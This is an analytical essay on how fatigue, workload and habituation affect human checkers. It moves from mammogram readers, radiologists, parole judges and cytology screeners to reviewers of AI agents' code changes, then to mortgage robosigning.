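In England, two specialists, called readers, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays), and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. A recall corresponds to rejecting an item, and it is a false alarm if the woman turns out not to have cancer. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the records of 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, who took a median of 36 seconds per woman.

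Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, or 0.82%. Another 2,046 were diagnosed with cancer within the next three years, after symptoms appeared. If all of those later cancers had been visible at screening, the hit rate of the whole process would have been 81%. The true figure is probably higher, because some of them would have started growing after the screening.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted how many cases each reader had examined since their last gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions. They found no significant change in cancer detection across 200 consecutive cases, which take two hours at the median pace. The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.69% by the 100th case and 3.24% by the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the drop in the recall rate from the first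 case to the 200th would mean 28,400 fewer women recalled each year.

Recalls and reading times fell whether readers saw the women in order of appointment or in reverse, so the fall in recalls did not happen because the later women were easier to clear. The data came from a trial in which, for about half of the batches, one reader worked in each direction. If differences between the women had caused the fall, people reading in reverse would have recalled more women as they went on. Recalls and reading times also fell in sessions of every length, so the pattern did not come from fast, confident readers choosing to work for longer.

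The trial was originally meant to reduce the effect of the vigilance decrement. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reasoned that two readers who follow the same order will both be least alert for the same women. If one of them worked backwards, they would be least alert for different women. The researchers designed the trial to detect an increase of one detected cancer for every 2,000 women screened.

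They did not get it. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, report the results for 1,194,147 women in 37,688 batches:

| | Both readers in the same order | Readers in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% |

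None of these differences was significant. The margin of error for cancer detection ran from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04, which rules out the 0.05-point gain the researchers had hoped for. But a typical batch covered only 35 women and took about half an hour or less, and reversing the order within each batch does little to offset a decline that builds up over several batches in a row.

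The 2024 analysis did cover those longer sessions, and its results rule out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline. It estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five further cases, with a margin of error from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Compounded from the 10th case to the 200th, that is a fall of about 7%, with a range from a 20% fall to a 3% rise.

### A small fall in Norway

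Norwegian records do show a modest decline. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches*. Each radiologist scored mammograms from 1 to 5 for suspicion, and any mammogram scored 2 or more went to a discussion between readers. The table gives the study's estimates of the hit and false alarm rates at different positions in a batch. The last two columns apply the formulas from the first section to these rates.

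| Position in batch | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 | 0.21 |
| 100th | 86.9% | 4.5% | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| 200th | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.80 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 | 0.46 |

Discrimination hardly changed, so a stricter threshold alone would produce nearly all of the decline in the hit rate.

A similar shift could explain the English figures. Suppose that 1% of the women had cancer and that a reader began a session with a hit rate of 80%. If a stricter threshold alone brought recalls down from 4.66% to 3.24%, the hit rate would drop to about 74%, a relative fall of about 7%. This is the same as the central estimate from the English records. Both countries may therefore have had the same small decline, which only the Norwegian study could detect.

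Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a threshold shift but explain the difference between the countries another way. They suggest that English readers may recall women so readily that a slightly stricter threshold spares only those with the faintest signs, very few of whom have cancer. Norwegian readers may have started from a threshold where the same shift misses more cancers. When Taylor-Phillips and colleagues say that accuracy improved, they mean that readers made more correct decisions in total, and their analysis found no corresponding rise in d′.

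The true Norwegian hit rates were lower than the reported ones, because Backmann and colleagues could count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist had caught it. Some centres also seem to have put women with suspicious findings first, since radiologists found cancer almost twice as often in the first three readings of a batch as in those after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues left those three readings out of their estimates, but any similar sorting later in the batch could have affected the trend.

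They suggest a batch size of about 60 to 70, but their figures show no sudden drop in the hit rate at that point. It falls by about two percentage points for every hundred cases, so any cut-off is a compromise between missed cancers and false alarms.

A reader's threshold rises during a session, perhaps because the reader is adjusting to how rare cancer is, as people do in laboratory searches for rare targets. Time away seems to undo some of the adjustment. English readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a day's reading and about 4.7% when they resumed after a break of 20 minutes or more. Breaks may therefore make checkers more suspicious as well as more rested.

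### Errors late in a long shift

The mammography sessions lasted a few hours at most. Radiologists in hospitals and remote reading services often work much longer, and they appear to perform worse.

Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, studied 2,922,377 examinations at a company whose radiologists read images remotely. Later reviews found a serious disagreement with the first reading in 4,294 of them (0.15%). Shifts with such a disagreement averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

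That contrast sounds damning, but a busy shift also gives a radiologist more chances to make a mistake. Suppose every examination carried the same risk, however busy the shift. The expected volume of a shift with a mistake would then depend only on the average volume of all shifts (68) and its standard deviation (60):

(68² + 60²) ÷ 68 ≈ 121

Hanna and colleagues found almost exactly this, so their comparison gives no reason to think that radiologists on busy shifts made more mistakes per examination.

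The discrepancies came nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between the 10th and 12th hours. If the risk of a discrepancy had been constant and the work evenly spread, the average in a 12-hour shift would have been six hours, so either the risk rose or radiologists read far more images towards the end.

In a smaller study, Ruutiainen and colleagues looked at 8,062 images that trainee radiologists had read. Major discrepancies affected 2% of the images read in the final two hours of a shift and 1% of those read earlier, according to *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019). Health Imaging's *Sleepy docs make for sloppy reports* says the trainees worked 12-hour overnight shifts, so the time of night may have mattered as well as the hours worked.

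The hospital later shortened its night shifts from 12 hours to 10. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that the major discrepancy rate for CT scans then fell from 2.2% to 1.1%. Removing two hours could halve the rate by itself only if about half of the discrepancies, or more, had occurred in those hours. Trainees may also have worked better throughout the shift because they were less tired from previous nights, or something else may have changed at the same time.

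Volume may matter too, despite the problem with Hanna's comparison. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, counted errors per 1,000 examinations at one American medical centre:

| Examinations in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.6 |

In another grouping, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 examinations. That is 2.26 times the lowest rate, or 126% higher, not the 226% that the paper gives. Ivanovic and colleagues chose the dividing lines that best separated the error rates, which tends to exaggerate differences. The centre's checks found only a fraction of all errors. The researchers also could not adjust for how hard the examinations were. Busy shifts may contain more simple scans. If so, the real effect of volume would be larger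 than it appears in the table.

Some hospitals have found no such pattern. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (2024) found no significant change in accuracy when the workload rose by almost half from each shift to the next. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) describes a hospital where seniors corrected night-time reports no more often than daytime ones. That hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and gives staff 24 hours of rest before a night shift, but its night staff also had fewer reports to write per hour.

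Experiments give better evidence that long hours can reduce skill as well as shift the threshold. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe one in which 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones before and after a day's work. The readers' accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another, 12 radiologists scored 0.926 by day and 0.806 after a night shift. The score combines results across different thresholds, so a stricter threshold alone would not lower it. A checker near the end of a long day may therefore have a different problem from one who has been reading for an hour, and may need sleep more than a short break.

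### Judges, nurses and decision fatigue

In psychology, decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions wears people down until they fall back on an easy or habitual choice. For a parole judge, the easy choice may be to leave a prisoner in prison, and for someone approving an AI agent's actions, it is probably to click "approve".

In the best-known study, published in 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight experienced judges in Israel. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The rate dropped almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

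In the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. In the data Weinshall-Margel and Shapard collected, prisoners without lawyers succeeded 15% of the time, and those with lawyers 35%. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for legal representation. On those figures, a shift from represented to unrepresented prisoners would lower the success rate by at most 20 percentage points, which is too little to explain a drop from 65% to almost nothing.

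Andreas Glöckner found another possible cause in 2016. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, and unfavourable ones about five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will therefore tend to end sessions with refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this planning could produce a good part of the drop in favourable rulings without any fatigue. I would treat the original figures as an overestimate of an effect that may not exist.

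Hunger doesn't seem to make judges harsher everywhere, either. In a 2023 paper, Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen analyzed roughly half a million criminal cases in Pakistan and India and found that judges fasting for Ramadan became more lenient. This is only indirect evidence about the Israeli judges, because fasting for religious reasons may affect people differently from waiting for lunch.

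Research in healthcare initially seemed to support decision fatigue. Jeffrey Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that the odds of a doctor prescribing antibiotics for a respiratory infection were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a session than in the first. In 2019 Julia Allan and colleagues studied about 4,000 calls to nurses on a Scottish helpline. The odds that a nurse would send a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call the nurse had taken since their last break.

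*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025) later tested for decision fatigue more rigorously. David Andersson and colleagues examined decisions by staff on a similar national helpline in Sweden, using parts of the schedule where calls went almost at random to more or less tired staff. They predicted in advance that tired staff would rate cases as more urgent and rely more on their own usual judgment. In every main test, the data favoured no effect over the predicted one by a factor of more than 22.

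The Swedish result should count for more than the earlier ones because its design addresses the objection that undermined the parole study, that cases that arrive late may differ from those that arrive early. It does not rule out a small effect or one that appears only in certain jobs. None of these studies measures a miss rate. We can't tell whether a judge who grants fewer requests after two hours is making worse decisions or better ones, because nobody knows which prisoners should have been released.

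### Legal limits on a day's work

Some governments have limited workloads even though the science is unsettled. American laboratories check cervical smears for early signs of cancer, and until the late 1980s some of their staff had very heavy workloads. The Wall Street Journal exposed failings in these laboratories in 1987, and Congress held hearings the following spring, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2009), the US government's official journal. The resulting law required a daily limit on slides so that staff would have enough time for each one. Congress left the number to officials, who set it in 1992, according to an earlier notice in the Federal Register.

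The current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, prohibits anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours or finishing 100 in less than eight hours, an average of just under five minutes per slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener and reconsider it at least every six months.

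The supervisor bases this limit partly on a recheck of at least 10% of the cases that the screener passed as negative. The recheck may reveal little about an individual screener. A screener who passes 100 slides a day for 120 days will have about 1,200 of them rechecked. If 2 in every 1,000 contained a missed abnormality, the recheck would include only two or three such slides, too few to distinguish a good screener from a mediocre one.

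There is little evidence about the right daily limit for slides. Most of it concerns imaging systems that pick out the parts of a slide a person should look at. US regulators allowed 200 slides a day when they approved the first such system in 2003, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues then found, in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using that system exceeded 100. A second team got similar results with a rival system. But each study followed only three screeners, as Elsheikh explains in a later article, so neither provides much evidence about how the limit should vary from person to person.

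Most of the missed abnormalities were in areas the system had shown the screener. People who hurried were therefore failing to recognise or misjudging what they saw, and better software for directing their gaze would not have helped much. Something similar could happen if a tool highlights the riskiest lines of an AI agent's work and an employer responds by doubling the number of steps each person must approve.

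Proposed limits still vary. ASCT's *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012) suggested that 70 slides a day might be more appropriate for automated screening. The Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), New York's draft standards from August, would allow 80 cervical and other gynaecological slides. These limits are not all based on the same way of counting slides, but the spread suggests that researchers have not found a point at which accuracy drops suddenly.

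A daily cap also lets people work without a break. It prevents haste and very long days, which fairly good evidence shows are harmful, but it doesn't stop a threshold from rising within the first hour.

### Expertise, pace and feedback

The mammogram readers had advantages over people in laboratory watches. They were all qualified, and the screening programme required each to read at least 5,000 cases a year. Experience may partly protect people from the effects of tiredness. In one experiment that Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe, a day's work lowered trainees' accuracy at finding lung nodules from 79% to 75% but did not measurably affect senior radiologists. Experience is less likely to prevent a shift in threshold, since the rarity of targets affected professionals and novices about equally in the pooled laboratory studies, and the mammogram readers' thresholds rose too.

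The readers also chose their own pace and breaks, and a mammogram stays on the screen until its reader decides. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study at an international airport suggesting that pace matters. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour and stop when they liked caught as many simulated threats as those who worked the usual 20 minutes. Detection declined over time mainly when bags came quickly. Someone approving an AI agent's steps can in principle take as long as they like, but they are under pressure to hurry if the agent stops and waits for every answer.

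Feedback is probably the hardest of these advantages to reproduce. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that English readers compare their results with their colleagues' and take a test every year, and that their centres hold monthly reviews of cancers found between screenings. A reader can therefore learn about a missed cancer, even if it takes a year or two. Learning about misses could lower a reader's threshold, as false feedback did in Kunar and colleagues' experiment, whereas the item-by-item feedback in laboratory searches tended to raise it.

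No study has varied expertise, pace and feedback separately in real work, so their relative importance is unknown. A person approving software changes may have expertise and a suitable pace but lack feedback, because a bad change can go unnoticed for months and few organisations trace it back to whoever approved it.

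## Code review in working organizations before and after AI

Software companies keep every code change, the names of the people who approved it and their comments. They could use these records to learn about bugs that reviewers missed, much as mammogram readers eventually hear about some of the cancers they missed. The records include far more reviews than any experiment, and the latest ones cover the months when AI agents took over much of the programming. But nobody knows how many bugs were in the code the reviewers checked.

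### Cisco, Microsoft and Mozilla

For ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers at Cisco reviewed every change to a conferencing product before adding it to the main code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Cisco ran the study jointly with SmartBear, which sold the reviewing software.

Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines or when they read faster than about 400 to 500 lines an hour. The article also recommends stopping after an hour, but that limit comes largely from combining its advice to read no more than 400 lines at once and no more than 400 an hour. A slower reader would need more than an hour to read 400 lines, so this calculation doesn't show that people tire after 60 minutes.

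The number of defects found per thousand lines is also a doubtful measure of how well people review, because a long change may contain fewer defects per line, perhaps because much of it is routine. SmartBear met this problem in about 15% of the reviews, where the author had added notes to guide the reviewer and reviewers found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers had relied on the notes and checked only what they mentioned. SmartBear read 300 of these reviews and preferred the first explanation, because many reviewers had disputed the notes or looked at other parts of the code. This showed that those reviewers were paying attention, but not how many defects they missed.

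*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect. At least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain.

*Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, points out that the title doesn't follow from the figure. Suppose reviewers write 100 comments, and 15 of them each identify a different bug. The reviewers caught 75% of the bugs if the code contained 20, but only 10% if it contained 150. The share of comments that identify bugs is 15% either way. That share would rise if the reviewers stopped commenting on variable names, even though they would catch no more bugs.

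In Microsoft's records, reviewers' comments were more useful when they knew the code. Developers judged 33% of the comments on their code useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the product, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it.

In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015) examined 28,127 reviews that had approved a change at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, during 2013. They concluded that 15,188 of the reviews, or 54%, had missed a bug.

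Kononenko and colleagues found these bugs with a method called SZZ, which works backwards from later repairs. It takes the lines that a repair deleted or replaced and identifies the change that last touched those lines as the source of the bug. But Mozilla's developers used the same kind of ticket for bugs and for new features, so the researchers had to treat every ticket as a bug. A sound change could therefore count as a missed bug because someone later rewrote one of its lines to add a feature.

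The method makes other mistakes too. When Kononenko and colleagues checked 429 of its results, 9% were only changes to formatting, comments or blank lines. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used SZZ on open-source projects after removing tickets that did not describe bugs. An AI model then checked whether the blamed lines had really caused the problem, and accepted only 736 of 1,168 links. Some bugs, on the other hand, are missing from the Mozilla figure because nobody had fixed them within six months of the end of the study.

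Even if measured perfectly, the 54% figure would only be the share of approved changes that contained a bug. To calculate the miss rate, which is the share of buggy changes that reviewers approved, we would also need to know how many buggy changes they rejected. If reviewers approved 100 changes, 54 of them buggy, and rejected another 54 buggy changes, their miss rate would be 50%. If they had rejected 486 buggy changes instead, it would be 10%.

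Mozilla's records suggest that reviewers do worse when they have large changes to review, long queues or less experience. In each case, the changes were more likely to need a later fix. Part of the link with size comes from the method, because later tickets are more likely to touch lines from a larger change. The link with queue length remained after the researchers allowed for size, but it was weak. All the factors together explained less than a fifth of the variation.

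### Four hundred reviewers of AI agents' code

Yu and colleagues looked for signs that people become less careful as they review more AI-written code. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They studied 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, and compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

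| | First tenth of a reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Formally requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Neither (mostly comments only) | about 61% | about 52% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines, therefore fell by 22%. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the average approval rate rose by less, from 30.5% to 36.6%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change. The rise was statistically clear only for reviews of Copilot, the agent with the most reviewers.

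The approval rate here is the share of reviews, not of pull requests, that ended in approval. A pull request can go through several rounds of comments before someone approves it, and each round counts as a review. Part of the rise could therefore be because agents needed fewer rounds to get a change right.

Reviewers became more lenient with agents' pull requests but not with human-written ones. Yu and colleagues collected another 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' work and 37.8% of people's. By June, the rate for human work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents was 10 percentage points higher. The study compares monthly totals because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent code in both periods to measure how individual reviewers changed. It is also unclear why approval of human work fell.

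Approvals rose only for agents' code, but this could also be because the agents improved while human programmers did not. The main agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality.

Yu and colleagues reply that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects reliably. Experience could also raise approvals without making anyone careless, because developers who learn to give an agent clearer instructions may get better code to review. The reviewer is often the person who gave the agent its task. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the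 code was the developer who had invoked the agent.

The formulas from the first section show that the two explanations can produce the same records but imply different miss rates. If 19% of the agents' early pull requests were bad, and reviewers formally requested changes to half of the bad ones and 2% of the sound ones, they would request changes in about 11% of reviews, as they did at the start. The rate would fall to the later figure of 5.6% if the share of bad pull requests dropped to 7.5% and the reviewers stayed exactly as careful. It would also fall to 5.6% if 19% were still bad but the reviewers wanted more evidence before objecting, so that their hit rate fell from 50% to about 28%. The miss rate would be 50% in the first case and 72% in the second.

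Yu and colleagues favour habituation mainly because comments dropped. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that people who had rationally come to trust the agents would approve more but inspect just as deeply. This is not convincing, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write. Better code would also lead the same reviewers to approve more and comment less.

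Workload may also matter. The median time from a pull request's opening to its review rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early period to 13.5 hours in their later one. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests spent most of that time waiting in a queue.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026) returned to the same reviewers to test whether their comments had also become emptier. Across 10,104 comments, it found no decline in length, variety of vocabulary, references to specific pieces of code or concrete requests. This is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers were losing interest. But someone who approves a change without reading it writes no comment, so the comments studied come disproportionately from changes that people did read.

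### A company told to double its output

The GitHub reviewers worked on many different projects, and some were probably volunteers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of paid developers at one mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within a year. The company set no limit on spending for AI tools. The study uses company records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

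The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Silent approvals, in which a person approves without writing anything, stayed at roughly half of all pull requests. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

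People were doing more reviewing, even though these percentages make it look like less. The table applies the shares to the growth in volume, assuming both start from the same period.

| | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
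| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |

With 1.5 times as many reviewers, each person would have commented on about 10% more pull requests than before and approved nearly twice as many without comment. He et al. found a similar pattern for the median reviewer, who kept commenting in about three reviews a month while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem more likely to have a fixed amount of attention than to have stopped caring, though the effect on each change is similar either way. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so attention per line probably fell even further.

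A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. Late in the study, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the fall in human review was due to policy. Managers could in principle have chosen the safest changes for this process.

Reviewers gave AI-labelled changes at least as much attention as unlabelled ones. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled and unlabelled pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-labelled ones got about 9% more human comments after the mandate, were about as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The decline therefore seems to have affected reviewing in general. But the labels were not assigned at random, and the few changes still unlabelled by the end may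 have been unusual.

### What reverts cannot reveal

If reviewers were letting more bugs through, the company might have had to undo, or "revert", more changes. Instead, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they also warn that many problems never lead to a revert.

A revert happens only when someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Developers often fix the bug with a new change instead, especially once other code depends on the faulty part. A security hole that nobody has exploited causes no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain.

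The company's data on bug fixes are less reassuring than its data on reverts. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests of all kinds. They could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs, which AI makes easier, or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change. That test counts only fixes by the same author in the same repository, so it would miss a bug that a colleague fixed or that was found a month later.

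Comparisons between AI-labelled changes and others are even weaker evidence. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, meaning they less often undid earlier changes. That doesn't measure how often someone later reverted the AI-labelled pull requests themselves.

Even a complete count of escaped bugs would not give the miss rate, because the count also depends on how many bugs there were to find. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes used to contain a bug and reviewers missed 40% of them, so four bugs got through. If better tools cut the number of changes with bugs to 5 and reviewers now missed 80% of those, four would still get through, even though the miss rate had doubled.

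### AI and human pull requests in the same projects

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares how people review AI and human work in the same GitHub projects. It uses AIDev, as Yu and colleagues did, but covers all recorded reviews of 9,616 pull requests by agents and 5,574 by people.

| | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
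| Some recorded human participation | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Only humans reviewed it (share of reviewed pull requests) | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that were commands to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |
| Other human review comments per pull request | 0.43 | 0.74 |

People took part about equally often in reviews of agent and human pull requests, but a quarter of their comments on agents' work were instructions, such as telling the agent to fix a failed test. The last row, calculated from counts reported by Duma and colleagues, excludes both these instructions and messages to other automated tools. By that measure, people wrote about 40% less about each agent pull request than about each human one.

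This seems to conflict with the company records, where AI-labelled changes drew slightly more comments. The results may differ because Duma and colleagues did not allow for the size or difficulty of the changes. The setting may also matter, since colleagues often use comments to teach one another and have less reason to explain a point of style to an agent. Some of the remaining comments are remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me" rather than criticism.

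Duma and colleagues could not see approvals made without a comment, so they counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed. The true rate of human participation is therefore probably higher for both kinds of pull request. Silent approvals made up more than half of all human reviews at the company, where the researchers could see them.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend from Yu and colleagues. In their sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for human work. They suggest that developers were at first willing to merge agents' code without checking it and later began treating it like code written by people.

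Both trends could be real. Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided, so more changes could have been reviewed even as reviews became more lenient. The two studies also cover periods that barely overlap. But Agarwal and colleagues show that such findings can depend on how the developer who invoked the agent is classified. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

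### Reviewers' own accounts

Reviewers can at least say whether they read a change properly, which records of comments and approvals can't show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Each question went to only some respondents. About 640 to 900 people answered each question about how often a problem occurred, and about 240 to 320 answered each question about whether it had become more common since people began writing code with AI.

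| | Happens at least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Fifty-six percent said reviewing drained them more than it used to, while 24% disagreed. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs" (pull requests).

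Another interviewee said that reviewers used to read a trusted colleague's code less closely than a newcomer's. Now they can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read, so the interviewee felt that every pull request needed as much scrutiny as an intern's. In the first section's terms, reviewers can no longer use the author's identity to judge how likely a change is to be bad, so they can't set a different threshold for each author.

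Paying less attention to detail is not always a failure. Of the reviewers asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had shifted towards larger questions such as design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. Some said this was possible because automated tools now caught the small mistakes. Others had too much to read and had to choose what to focus on. A reviewer who concentrates on design may catch more bad ideas but fewer wrong conditions in the code, and a single miss rate would not show the difference.

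Only 9% of the people invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. People are also poor judges of their own thoroughness. In a separate part of the survey, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Reviewers in the experiments with known bugs were not good at explaining why they missed bugs, so these impressions are weak evidence of how well reviewers catch them.

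### How far the studies agree

Most of this evidence suggests that each change now gets less human scrutiny. Reviewers on GitHub wrote fewer comments per review as they gained experience with agents. At the company, the share of changes with a written human comment nearly halved. Many of the surveyed developers said they were reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to. An exception is that a growing share of agents' work gets at least one human review. The agreement among the papers is somewhat weaker evidence than their number suggests, because both papers led by Yu and the one led by Duma use the same collection of pull requests.

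The evidence for habituation is weaker than the evidence for overload. At the company, the number of changes per reviewer doubled while the number each person commented on hardly changed, which is enough to explain the fall without any change in attitude. The surveyed developers also described overload. An employer who blames habit might rotate reviewers, as Yu and colleagues recommend, but rotation would not reduce the number of changes each person has to review.

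None of the 2026 studies of human reviewers measured the share of bugs that reviewers missed. That share probably rose as scrutiny fell, since reviewers in the experiments missed many known bugs even when they were trying to find them. But the size of any increase is unknown, and reviewers could have limited the harm by concentrating on the riskiest changes.

Companies could narrow this gap with data they already hold. For the same set of changes, they could count the bugs reviewers caught before merging and the bugs found later, by tracing repairs back to the changes that introduced them. Dividing the first count by the sum of both would give an upper limit on the reviewers' hit rate, because some missed bugs would still be undiscovered. Yang and colleagues collected both kinds of bugs to test AI reviewers, but they drew the two samples separately, so the proportions can't be used to estimate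 how many bugs people missed.

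## Institutions that approved files in bulk without reading them

A developer who approves a code change without comment may still have read it, but in the mortgage and insurance cases below, signers said they had not read the files. Doctors who dismiss drug-safety alerts are a less clear example, because experts who re-examined their decisions have often agreed with them.

### Mortgage affidavits

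In 23 US states and other jurisdictions, a lender that wants to foreclose on a home has to go to court. An employee of the servicer, the company that collects the payments, usually swears in an affidavit that the borrower is behind and states how much is owed. Judges often decided these cases on the documents alone, so having the employee check these facts was one of the borrower's few protections.

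In *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), the inspector general of the US housing department (HUD) concluded that employees at the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages had routinely signed foreclosure documents without looking at the underlying records, a practice that became known as robosigning. The table gives figures for four servicers, one of which is not among those five.

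| Servicer | Documents per signer | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Up to 600 a day | 18 seconds or less (over 100 in a suggested half-hour) |
| Bank of America (one manager) | About 100 a day | 18 seconds or less |
| GMAC (one team leader) | About 400 a day | At most 72 seconds, in an eight-hour day |
| OneWest (one vice-president) | About 750 a week | 30 seconds or less, by her own estimate |

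Some signers probably overestimated the time they took. The OneWest figures come from *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), taken for the Circuit Court for Palm Beach County, Florida. Johnson-Seck also testified that she signed for about ten minutes a day, or four seconds per document. A second manager at Bank of America estimated that she spent two to three minutes on each document and up to two hours a day signing. In July 2010 she signed 8,884 documents, or about 420 per working day, which would have taken at least 14 hours a day at her estimated pace.

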